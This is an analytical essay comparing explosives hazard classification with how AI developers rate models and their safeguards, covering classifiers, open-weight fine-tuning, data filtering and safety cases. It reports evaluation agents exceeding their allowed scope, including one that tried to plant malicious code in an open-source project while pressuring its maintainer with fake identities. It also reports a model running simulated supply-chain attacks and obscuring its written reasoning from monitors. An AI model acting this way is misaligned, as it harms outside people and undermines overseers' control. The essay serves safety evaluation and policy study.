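There is a good case that CB-2 draws the line in the wrong place, since a government that already has experts may be the actor most able to use such help. Anthropic partly addressed this by giving Fable 5 new classifiers that block advanced biology research, even though the model was below the threshold, and it kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. The rating did not require this protection, so the public got it only because Anthropic chose to provide it.

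### What each judgement describes

The cards contain judgements about three different things: the model, the protected version and the overall risk.

| Anthropic's judgement | What it describes |
|---|---|
| CB-1 reached (as a precaution), CB-2 not reached | the model |
| Lower of two cyber tiers | the model |
| No more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 gives | Fable |
| Safeguards "extremely difficult" to break, though not impossible | Fable |
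| Risk from known weapons low but not negligible | overall risk, with safeguards |
| Risk from new weapons low, but higher than for any earlier model (June) | overall risk, with safeguards |
| Risk from a model's own harmful actions "very low" in June, "low" in September | overall risk, across Anthropic's models |

The overall risk includes the risk that someone gets around the classifiers. In June, Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority. Fable's classifiers don't protect against someone who steals the weights, so a judgement about Fable alone would have left this risk out.

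The last row shows that an overall rating can change even when the evidence about a model stays much the same. Anthropic raised the risk to "low" in August after disclosing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but had become less certain of them.

Some findings about Mythos also apply to Fable. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would behave about as well as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. That reasoning holds for ordinary conversations, but when the classifiers intervene, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable's behaviour is a mixture of two models.

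### How Risk Reports count safeguards

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

Under this policy, Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall level of risk from all its models at the time. Each assessment combines what the models can do, how that could lead to catastrophe, and which safeguards reduce the danger. A system card covers one new release and explains how it changes the latest Risk Report. For instance, the August 2026 report covered the situation up to 15 July, so the card for Mythos 5.1 had to bring it up to date.

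Anthropic may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold if it already has the safeguards which that threshold requires. This saves work when the answer would not change what Anthropic does. But if the safeguards fail, Anthropic may have only a rough idea of how dangerous the model is without them.

Outsiders cannot fully check a Risk Report because Anthropic removes sensitive material from the public version. Version 3.4 includes rules on how to select external reviewers and what access they get.

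Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed. Loosening a classifier does not make the model more capable, so it would not trigger this duty. The next Risk Report would have to take the change into account, because it must cover the safeguards in use at the time. For explosives, by contrast, a new type of inner packaging alone can require a new classification before the next shipment.

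Safeguards can change more often than a model's weights. In June, Anthropic warned that it updates classifiers and system prompts on a different schedule from its models, and called some of its Fable 5 results a snapshot. It has documented some changes promptly. It revised the June card when it replaced a safeguard two days after release, and in September it published separate tests of the looser rule on searching source code.

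In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi objected that the move to version 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. The objection also applies to safeguards, because a company making an overall judgement can offset a more dangerous model with protections whose strength it largely assesses itself. In April, Anthropic clarified two passages that readers had questioned, including the definition of its threshold for automated AI research, but said neither change significantly altered the policy's substance.

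### Disputes over Fable's safeguards

The safeguard that Anthropic replaced in June had been invisible to users. A comment in the Hacker News discussion of the *System Card* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness at developing frontier AI without telling the user. An outside tester could have mistaken the weakened answers for the model's full ability and rated it too low. Since 11 June, requests for help developing frontier AI have gone to an Opus model, like requests flagged by the other classifiers.

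On 12 June, access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card. The suspension is weak evidence about Fable's classifiers, because it also covered the version without them. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. It defines such a jailbreak as one that is easy to find and to turn into an attack, and that works on many tasks with a highly capable model.

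Other critics thought the safeguards blocked too much. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the range of biology questions that sent users to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. He also noted that Fable's users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. He still considered Fable 5 the best model available, these restrictions aside.

Anthropic conceded at launch that it had put robustness and coverage first in order to release Fable sooner, and said it would make the classifiers more precise later. By September, it had reduced how many legitimate cybersecurity requests Fable blocked, though Fable 5.1 still blocked more of them than Anthropic's less capable Opus 5. The biological safeguards stayed the same, so a biologist with a harmless question could still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

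## AI models without their deployment safeguards: open weights and internal testing

Claude Fable's classifiers work only on requests that pass through Anthropic's systems. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it without such protection. Developers and outside evaluators also commonly run models without it, either before release or with the classifiers off.

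### What a download leaves behind

A provider that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, block a user, update a safeguard or withdraw the model altogether. As Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the provider can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. The downloaded copy keeps its trained refusals, but further training can remove them. In one experiment they cite, researchers did this to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 of computing.

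Toh and Jain conclude that an evaluation of the original model reveals little about modified copies. This is certainly true of evaluations of refusals, but less true of evaluations of capabilities, because a developer can build the most dangerous modified copy it can and test it before deciding whether to publish the original.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI rated its open-weight model, gpt-oss, by testing the most dangerous version its staff could make from the weights rather than the published model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web. For cybersecurity, it practised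 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker has to find a hidden piece of data. OpenAI did not release these versions.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to answer two questions about the larger of the two models:

1. Could attackers fine-tune it to reach High capability in either field? The modified versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High, even with OpenAI's own advanced training methods.
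2. Would its release significantly advance what open models could do in biology? On most evaluations, another open model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss might add marginally to what was available.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with other open models becomes weaker if developers use it repeatedly. If each new release is 5% better than the best open model before it, none is a significant advance, but after ten releases the best open model is 63% better than it was at the start. The High threshold does not rise with each release, so it matters more as models improve.

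However, whether the model reached the threshold in testing depended on how good the testers were at fine-tuning. OpenAI's staff probably had better tools than almost any attacker in 2025, but nobody can withdraw published weights, and later attackers will have better methods and more computing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that measured capability changes when AI agents can use more computing power. Later attackers may therefore get more capability out of the same weights than OpenAI measured in 2025.

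### How testers assessed the open models of 2026

By 2026, some open-weight models were much stronger than gpt-oss, and the public evidence about their dangers came mainly from governments. In July, AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also found that the open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. None of the three developers appears to have published a worst-case study like OpenAI's.

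A gap in months shows how quickly open models are catching up, but not whether any of them is safe to publish. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model could match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. The gap could also widen again. If such a model appears, its developer will have no way to monitor the downloaded copies.

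### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues considered the available techniques for open-weight models immature. Some developers try to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed this with fewer than 100 training examples. Filtering the knowledge out of the training data looked more robust.

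The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Researchers removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on such text. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand. The text used for this retraining came from as many as 25,000 research papers, according to the University of Oxford (2025). The research group EleutherAI reports in its own summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that the filter also removed a significant amount of harmless text, but the models kept most of their general performance.

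Resistance measured in training steps can sound stronger than it is. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack takes close to 10 hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. This estimate excludes the work of collecting suitable papers, and some attackers lack the skill to retrain a model. These may be larger obstacles than the cost of computing.

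Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, ran a similar experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others without viral proteins. They then compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

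| Improvement from the smallest model to the largest | All data | Viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Predictions for other proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered models gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but almost as much on everything else. The filter had more effect on larger models.

The drop in score varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, the score for viral proteins fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements. It fell by an average of 0.342 on the six sets for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 on the nine sets for the influenza family. The retrovirus sets account for more than half of the total drop. A developer who reported only the overall average would therefore overstate how well the filter protects against influenza.

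The protection also did not last. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on the missing proteins, it regained its full ability to model viral sequences for between $47 and $79 of computing. The original training took about 5,700 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The recovery took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, less than half a percent of that. Recovery takes more computing for larger models, but these models are all small by current standards, so it is unclear how far the trend continues.

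*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports a similar result for models trained on genomes. In some cases a model quickly recovered excluded knowledge, for instance by generalising from one species to another in the same genus.

Filtering has two further limits. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Filtering is also hard to apply to hacking because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the coding skill that makes a model useful can help an attacker.

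Some researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights, which the developer can remove before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this could produce two models from one training run, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. A thief who stole Claude Fable's weights would also have Claude Mythos. With this technique, the public version's weights would lack the dangerous knowledge, although a thief might be able to train it back in.

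A model trained on filtered data should get a lower capability rating than an unfiltered one, because filtering changes the weights themselves and the change remains when someone downloads them. But the rating should describe the model after a serious attempt to restore what the filter removed, as OpenAI's rating of gpt-oss did.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do often ask its developer to turn off the classifiers. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to solve a hacking challenge. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI tested seven models in 122 runs with the developers' cyber classifiers off. It also gave the agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have.

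In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of real-world harm.

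Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). But the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

The test conditions contributed to the behaviour. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In a number of runs, an error also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. These conditions do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

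AISI stressed that the agents did not break out of its test environment. They had no need to, since they already had internet access.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a harmless test of the same behaviour. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model could reach. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, and most scenarios began with a summary of earlier failed attempts.

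In tests before its release, with its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target uses, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

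These figures show that the behaviour in July was not limited to one model or one faulty test. They do not show how often Astra would attack outsiders during ordinary work, because AISI designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour. However, some runs ended before the model finished its attempt, so a longer test could have produced higher figures.

In the ten scenarios that had produced the most out-of-scope behaviour in early testing, Astra took unsanctioned actions in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. Without that sentence, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The automated reply was always to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval.

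Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main limitation. A model may behave differently if it suspects its surroundings are fake. They think this may explain some of Astra's behaviour but still find the results concerning.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The figure for Sol was without its production safeguards, according to *GPT-6 Astra* by the software consultancy noze. In another OpenAI simulation, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious warnings as Sol's.

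Both sets of results can be correct, because the tests used different scenarios and adding one sentence greatly changed AISI's own results. Neither 29.2% nor 0% is therefore a fixed property of Astra, whereas its success rate on a standard hacking task roughly is. But if a model attacks outsiders in even one realistic scenario, its developer cannot rely on its training alone.

### What a model can do and what a product allows

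The Astra simulations tested what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack an outsider. A later AISI test, Zero Energy, measured whether models could take over part of a well-defended simulated company network when asked to. Vishal Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

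AISI again tested the models with their safeguards disabled. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection but no security staff, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The results are strong evidence of the models' ability, but a customer who asked the public version of Astra to do the same would first have to get past its refusals, classifiers and monitoring.

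How much those protections reduce the risk has to be measured separately. AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour in its September simulations, but it did not test this. The share of successful runs would fall from 29.2% to 2.9% if the safeguards stopped 90% of the attacks, and to 0.3% if they stopped 99%. Finding out which figure is closer would require testing the classifiers in the same scenarios.

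Reasoning from the product back to the model is equally hard. Anthropic's mild judgement of Fable's help with hacking depends on classifiers. AISI tested Mythos 5, the same underlying model, with those classifiers off. A good rating for Fable would have given AISI's staff little reason to expect what happened in July.

| Where the model runs | Trained refusals | Provider's classifiers | Who can monitor it |
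|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | yes | yes | the provider |
| Downloaded copy | yes, until someone removes them | no | whoever runs it |
| Evaluator's test | usually | often off | the evaluator |
| Developer's internal use | depends on the version | depends on the project | the developer |

A developer's staff also start using a new model before its release. At that stage there may be no finished product to rate, and the model may have access to code and computers that no customer could reach. The developer therefore has to choose its precautions before it has full test results, much as GHS Category 1 covers explosives that nobody has yet assigned to a division.

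### Protection during internal use

During Astra's development, OpenAI relied on isolation and monitoring. AISI drew similar lessons for evaluators from its July incident. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and it checks that the model can solve each task by the intended route.

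These precautions can make a test less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which ruled out a repeat of what happened in July but also kept the models from using tools and information that a real attacker could find online. A model could therefore be more capable in an attacker's hands than in the test. This loss of realism seems acceptable, provided that the evaluator reports the restriction with the result.

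Monitoring can preserve more realism, because the model keeps its access until it does something suspicious. However, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which can make problems harder to spot. The detectors that inspect Astra's internal activity do not depend on this text, but the automated investigators that follow up their alerts partly do. Staff therefore need to retest a monitor that worked well on Sol before relying on it for Astra.

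## Where packaging and AI safeguards are alike and where they differ

Writers on AI safety often borrow from other dangerous industries, but apparently not from the classification of dangerous goods. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at the transport of hazardous materials, but only for its limits on acceptable risk. A search found no published comparison between hazard codes such as 1.4S and ratings of AI models, so the comparison below is original reasoning.

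A 1.4S code indicates what would happen if something in the package went off by accident, but not how likely that is. An equivalent claim about an AI product would be that a certain kind of user seeking a certain kind of harmful help will fail or have to spend more effort than the help is worth. The comparison depends on how well tests can support such a claim.

### What they have in common

In both fields, the harm depends on how the explosive is packed or the model is deployed. The same detonators can be classified 1.1B in one carton and 1.4S in another, and Claude Mythos and Claude Fable have the same weights but give users very different amounts of help with hacking. A classifier stops some of the model's answers from reaching the user, much as a box wall stops fragments. Dividers limit the explosion itself, and their nearest AI equivalent, filtering dangerous text out of the training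 data, is a looser match.

A rating also lapses when the configuration changes. A new inner packaging can require a new classification, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly lists the scope within which the argument holds as one of the four parts of any safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. But an AI rating can go out of date even if the product stays the same, whereas a carton that stays dry and undamaged for a year faces no new kinds of accident. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies may need new protections when attackers improve their methods, even if the model's capabilities stay constant.

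Finally, a test can leave out part of what its label covers. Until 2009, an explosive could be classified as 1.4S without anyone setting it off in an unconfined package. In AI, *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, checks a system's responses for hazardous content. According to its documentation, its list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm", but a buyer who sees only a good result could easily miss this. The gap in the 1.4S tests was easier to demonstrate because 1.4S, unlike the word "safe" on an AI product, had a definition precise enough for Canada to show which half of it nobody had tested.

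### How many clean tests are enough?

Test 6(d) normally consists of three trials. Suppose that all three are clean, and treat them as independent samples from a large number of packages, of which a share *p* would fail. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that the trials cannot exclude is the one that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

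(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By this calculation, a package that fails more than half of its trials could easily pass test 6(d). However, the calculation leaves out most of what the testers know. Each trial uses the same design of detonator in the same design of carton, and the same physics applies every time. The testers also set off the explosions themselves. A random sample of 3,000 real journeys would probably include no explosions, so the testers learn far more about the carton from three deliberate ones.

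Physical tests also show how close a package came to failing. Suppose a box has walls 10 mm thick, and the deepest fragments in three trials go 2, 2 and 3 mm into them. The average is 2.3 mm and the standard deviation 0.6 mm, so the outside of the wall is about 13 standard deviations from the average. If the depths follow a normal distribution, standard statistical tables give 95% confidence that the box would contain the fragments in at least 99% of such explosions. The three trials then rule out failure rates above 1%. If they were recorded only as passes, they would rule out only rates above 63%. The improvement comes from assuming that small differences between detonators produce small differences in depth.

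That assumption can fail near a limit. In the tests of steel pipes for laboratory samples, a 7-inch pipe held and barely deformed, while a 6-inch pipe lost a cap when the charge was slightly off centre. A few trials are therefore enough only for the arrangement tested, and only if the results are well within the limits.

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous help from an AI product and all fail. The table gives an upper limit of 0.1% for the success rate per attempt. Even at face value, that is not very reassuring, because an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

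The larger problem is that attackers look for something the testers missed, rather than drawing their attempts at random from the testers' list. Once one attacker finds it, others can copy it. If a tenth of later attempts use a jailbreak that always works, the overall success rate is about 10%, a hundred times the limit in the table. This could happen even if the testers made no mistakes. A refusal also shows little about how close an attack came to succeeding, whereas a fragment halfway through a wall is an obvious warning.

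In the tests of Fable 5, for example, the private contest drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks. The same formula would put the success rate at no more than 0.15%, but that limit clearly did not apply to AISI's experts, who found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. Bengio and colleagues describe a larger study that invited the public to attack AI models by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the material a model reads. It collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. A developer can use such results to fix the weaknesses people found, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many remain.

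A combined rating of a model and its safeguards therefore has to specify the attacker's skill, resources and time as well as a pass rate. Even then, it has to allow for new methods of attack.

Transport law mostly avoids this difficulty by treating deliberate misuse separately. The United Nations Model Regulations cover security in Part 1 and classification in Part 2. In a paper for the United Nations (2005), Britain proposed adding 13 entries from Division 1.4, including detonators and shaped charges in 1.4S, to the list of "high consequence" dangerous goods, which need extra protection against theft and terrorism. Britain paired each entry with its Division 1.1 counterpart in a table and argued that the milder-rated articles could do just as much harm. A terrorist can take a detonator out of its carton, so the carton does not reduce that danger. ADR, the European road agreement, now includes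 these entries in its own list. A box can have the mildest code in Class 1 and still need special security, just as an AI developer can release a product with strong safeguards and still guard the weights according to what the model can do without them.

### Output that has to leave

A package can keep everything in until the customer opens it, but a model's safeguards have to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, because the model is useful only if its answers reach users.

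It is sometimes impossible to judge whether an answer is harmful from the answer alone. *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of phishing. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse many ordinary office emails. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general biology.

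Stricter safeguards make an AI model worse for honest users because they block more harmless requests, whereas a detonator works just as well when it comes in a stronger carton. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. Such mistakes can also affect safety. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July 2026 commentary sympathetic to open models, describes a cyberattack in which guardrails kept closed models from helping the defenders, and an open-weight model helped instead.

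Reviewing a whole account reduces the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an investigator who can see hundreds of queries has much more evidence than a filter that judges them one at a time. But the investigator still cannot see what the user does elsewhere. The testers who got working attacks out of Fable 5.1 asked it for innocent-looking pieces and got the critical steps from another model.

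So no AI safeguard can guarantee, as a 1.4S package does, that nothing hazardous gets out. A combined rating of a model and its safeguards can still cover harms that require recognisable help, such as a complete attack on a particular piece of software. It is much weaker for harms that someone can cause by combining ordinary answers, and it would have to exclude those harms or leave them to a separate assessment.

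### Protection that stays on the server

A detonator's carton travels with it, while a provider's classifiers stay on the provider's computers. Stealing a model's weights is like taking a detonator out of its carton, because the classifiers are left behind, but the thief can also make any number of copies. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model without the classifiers, with the developer's permission. Toh and Jain point out that people then adapt the model, combine it with others and publish the results, which still more people adapt.

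Because an AI provider controls its safeguards centrally, it can also improve them for all its users at once, whereas a manufacturer who discovers a weak carton has to find and recall every one already shipped. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that collects newly discovered jailbreaks and retrains its assistant and classifiers on them every 24 hours.

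The provider can loosen its safeguards just as quickly, and users may not notice, because they generally cannot inspect a classifier the way a loader can see that a carton is crushed. A government can also intervene. When access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped in June 2026, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected to the power to switch off such a system "at once and unilaterally".

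If every change required a new classification, a product with daily updates would never have a valid one. Clymer and colleagues therefore assess the updating process together with the safeguards. Their conclusion holds only if the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its stated procedures. This is reasonable, but the rating then depends on what the developer does after the assessment. A 1.4S code also depends on people's conduct, since a packer could leave out a divider, but an inspector can check the carton against the approved design.

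Because the protection is remote, a combined rating of a model and its safeguards applies only to access through the provider's service, and only while the provider meets the conditions. It does not apply at all to downloaded weights.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The phishing example is part of a broader argument by Narayanan and Kapoor, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by examining the model alone, because the answer depends on where and how people use it. The exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. For most other misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be where the attack arrives, such as the scanners that check incoming email.

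They also want outsiders to lead red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. A developer has a reason not to build the most powerful attack it can, because doing so may reveal a danger it cannot prevent.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. This is right, but Cullen and the earlier writers, Narayanan and Kapoor, disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had written that training models to refuse was not useless.

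A better reply is that models can now carry out more of an attack themselves than they could in 2024. In the phishing example, the model writes some text and a person does the rest. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra could take over part of a simulated company network by itself. A model that carries out the whole attack has to find the target, break in and move through the network, so it receives much of the context that was missing when the model only wrote the email. It may still lack information about whether the owner has agreed to a test, but its developer can base safeguards on far more information.

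Narayanan and Kapoor wanted red teaming to give early warning if AI could automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish. A capability rating gives that warning. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to calling a model safe, but a weak one to calling it capable of something dangerous. Similarly, the energy of an explosive is worth knowing even though nobody can tell from it how a full carton will behave.

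In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use *downstream* for the safety of a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads at certain speeds, and *upstream* for safety matters that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control. In these terms, a 1.4S code is a downstream rating whose context is transport. Developers of general-purpose models need upstream assessments partly because they cannot list all the contexts in advance.

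### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Another option is to rate neither the model nor the product, but the expected harm. A limit on that harm is a *risk threshold*, much like the risk tolerance that Stelling and colleagues want companies to set. It might be a maximum increase in the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues compare risk thresholds with two other kinds:

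| Threshold | Advantage | Weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | easy to measure, even before training | very rough guide to risk | first filter |
| Capability | easier to test than risk | ignores attackers and society's defences | main trigger for safeguards |
| Risk | measures what people care about | estimates are unreliable | guide for setting the capability thresholds |

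They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out which capabilities would exceed that level, and relying mainly on tests of those capabilities.

Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that gives British limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. An annual probability above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a probability below one in a million is acceptable.

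Dangerous goods transport therefore has both hazard codes and risk limits. The code describes what a package would do in an accident. The risk also depends on how many loads travel, how often they crash and how many people live along the route. If 1,000 equally dangerous loads a year had to stay within the limit of one in a million, each could have only a one in a billion chance of such a disaster, and package tests alone could not show that the chance was that low.

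The AI proposal seems circular, because if risk estimates are too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model, they are also too unreliable for deciding where the capability threshold belongs. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this, and want the estimates to inform both decisions without determining either. Setting the limit in advance still helps, because a company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable.

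The company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. One suggested remedy is to divide the question among several assessors, which makes it harder for any one of them to steer the total. For a biological weapon, one might estimate how much the model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with obtaining the material, and others how much it helps with production and release.

A more serious gap concerns safeguards. To decide how strong they must be, a developer needs an estimate of the remaining risk, which capability thresholds were supposed to make less important. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) later brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss standard risk tiers. The experts favoured using numbers where possible, to clarify how dangerous capabilities lead to expected harm, and systematic qualitative models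 elsewhere. The organisers acknowledged that a complete standard would need further work.

### Safety cases for safeguards

Clymer and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to calculate the remaining risk. They set out a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, for an imaginary assistant that would be dangerous without its safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm.
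2. A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate team measures how much time an attacker would lose to account bans.
3. The developer uses a model of attackers' behaviour to convert the lost time into a reduction in risk.

In the third step, the expected damage per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce *p*(*t*), because an attacker who spends time on jailbreaks makes less progress on the weapon.

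As a simplified example, suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year and each attacker gives up after 30 days. With safeguards, each attacker spends 20 of those days on jailbreaks, which leaves 10 days of useful work with the model.

| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 1% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 6% | 1.2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1.5% | 0.3 |

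The assistant adds one success a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them, so the safeguards remove 90% of the added risk. Calculating this reduction requires knowing how dangerous the unprotected model is, but explosives testers can rate a carton of detonators without knowing what the same detonators would do in a loose pile.

The safety case also allows for attackers who adapt. After release, the red team keeps working, follows new jailbreaks online and may buy them on the black market. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation with example figures, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the limit, because each attack needed a long preparation. Responding within a month would be fast enough in that case but far too slow for an attack that needs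 only a few answers, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and much of the supporting evidence is expert judgement. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it does not apply to a state laboratory. This narrow scope is a weakness, but it is also a strength because readers can see exactly which attackers the rating leaves out.

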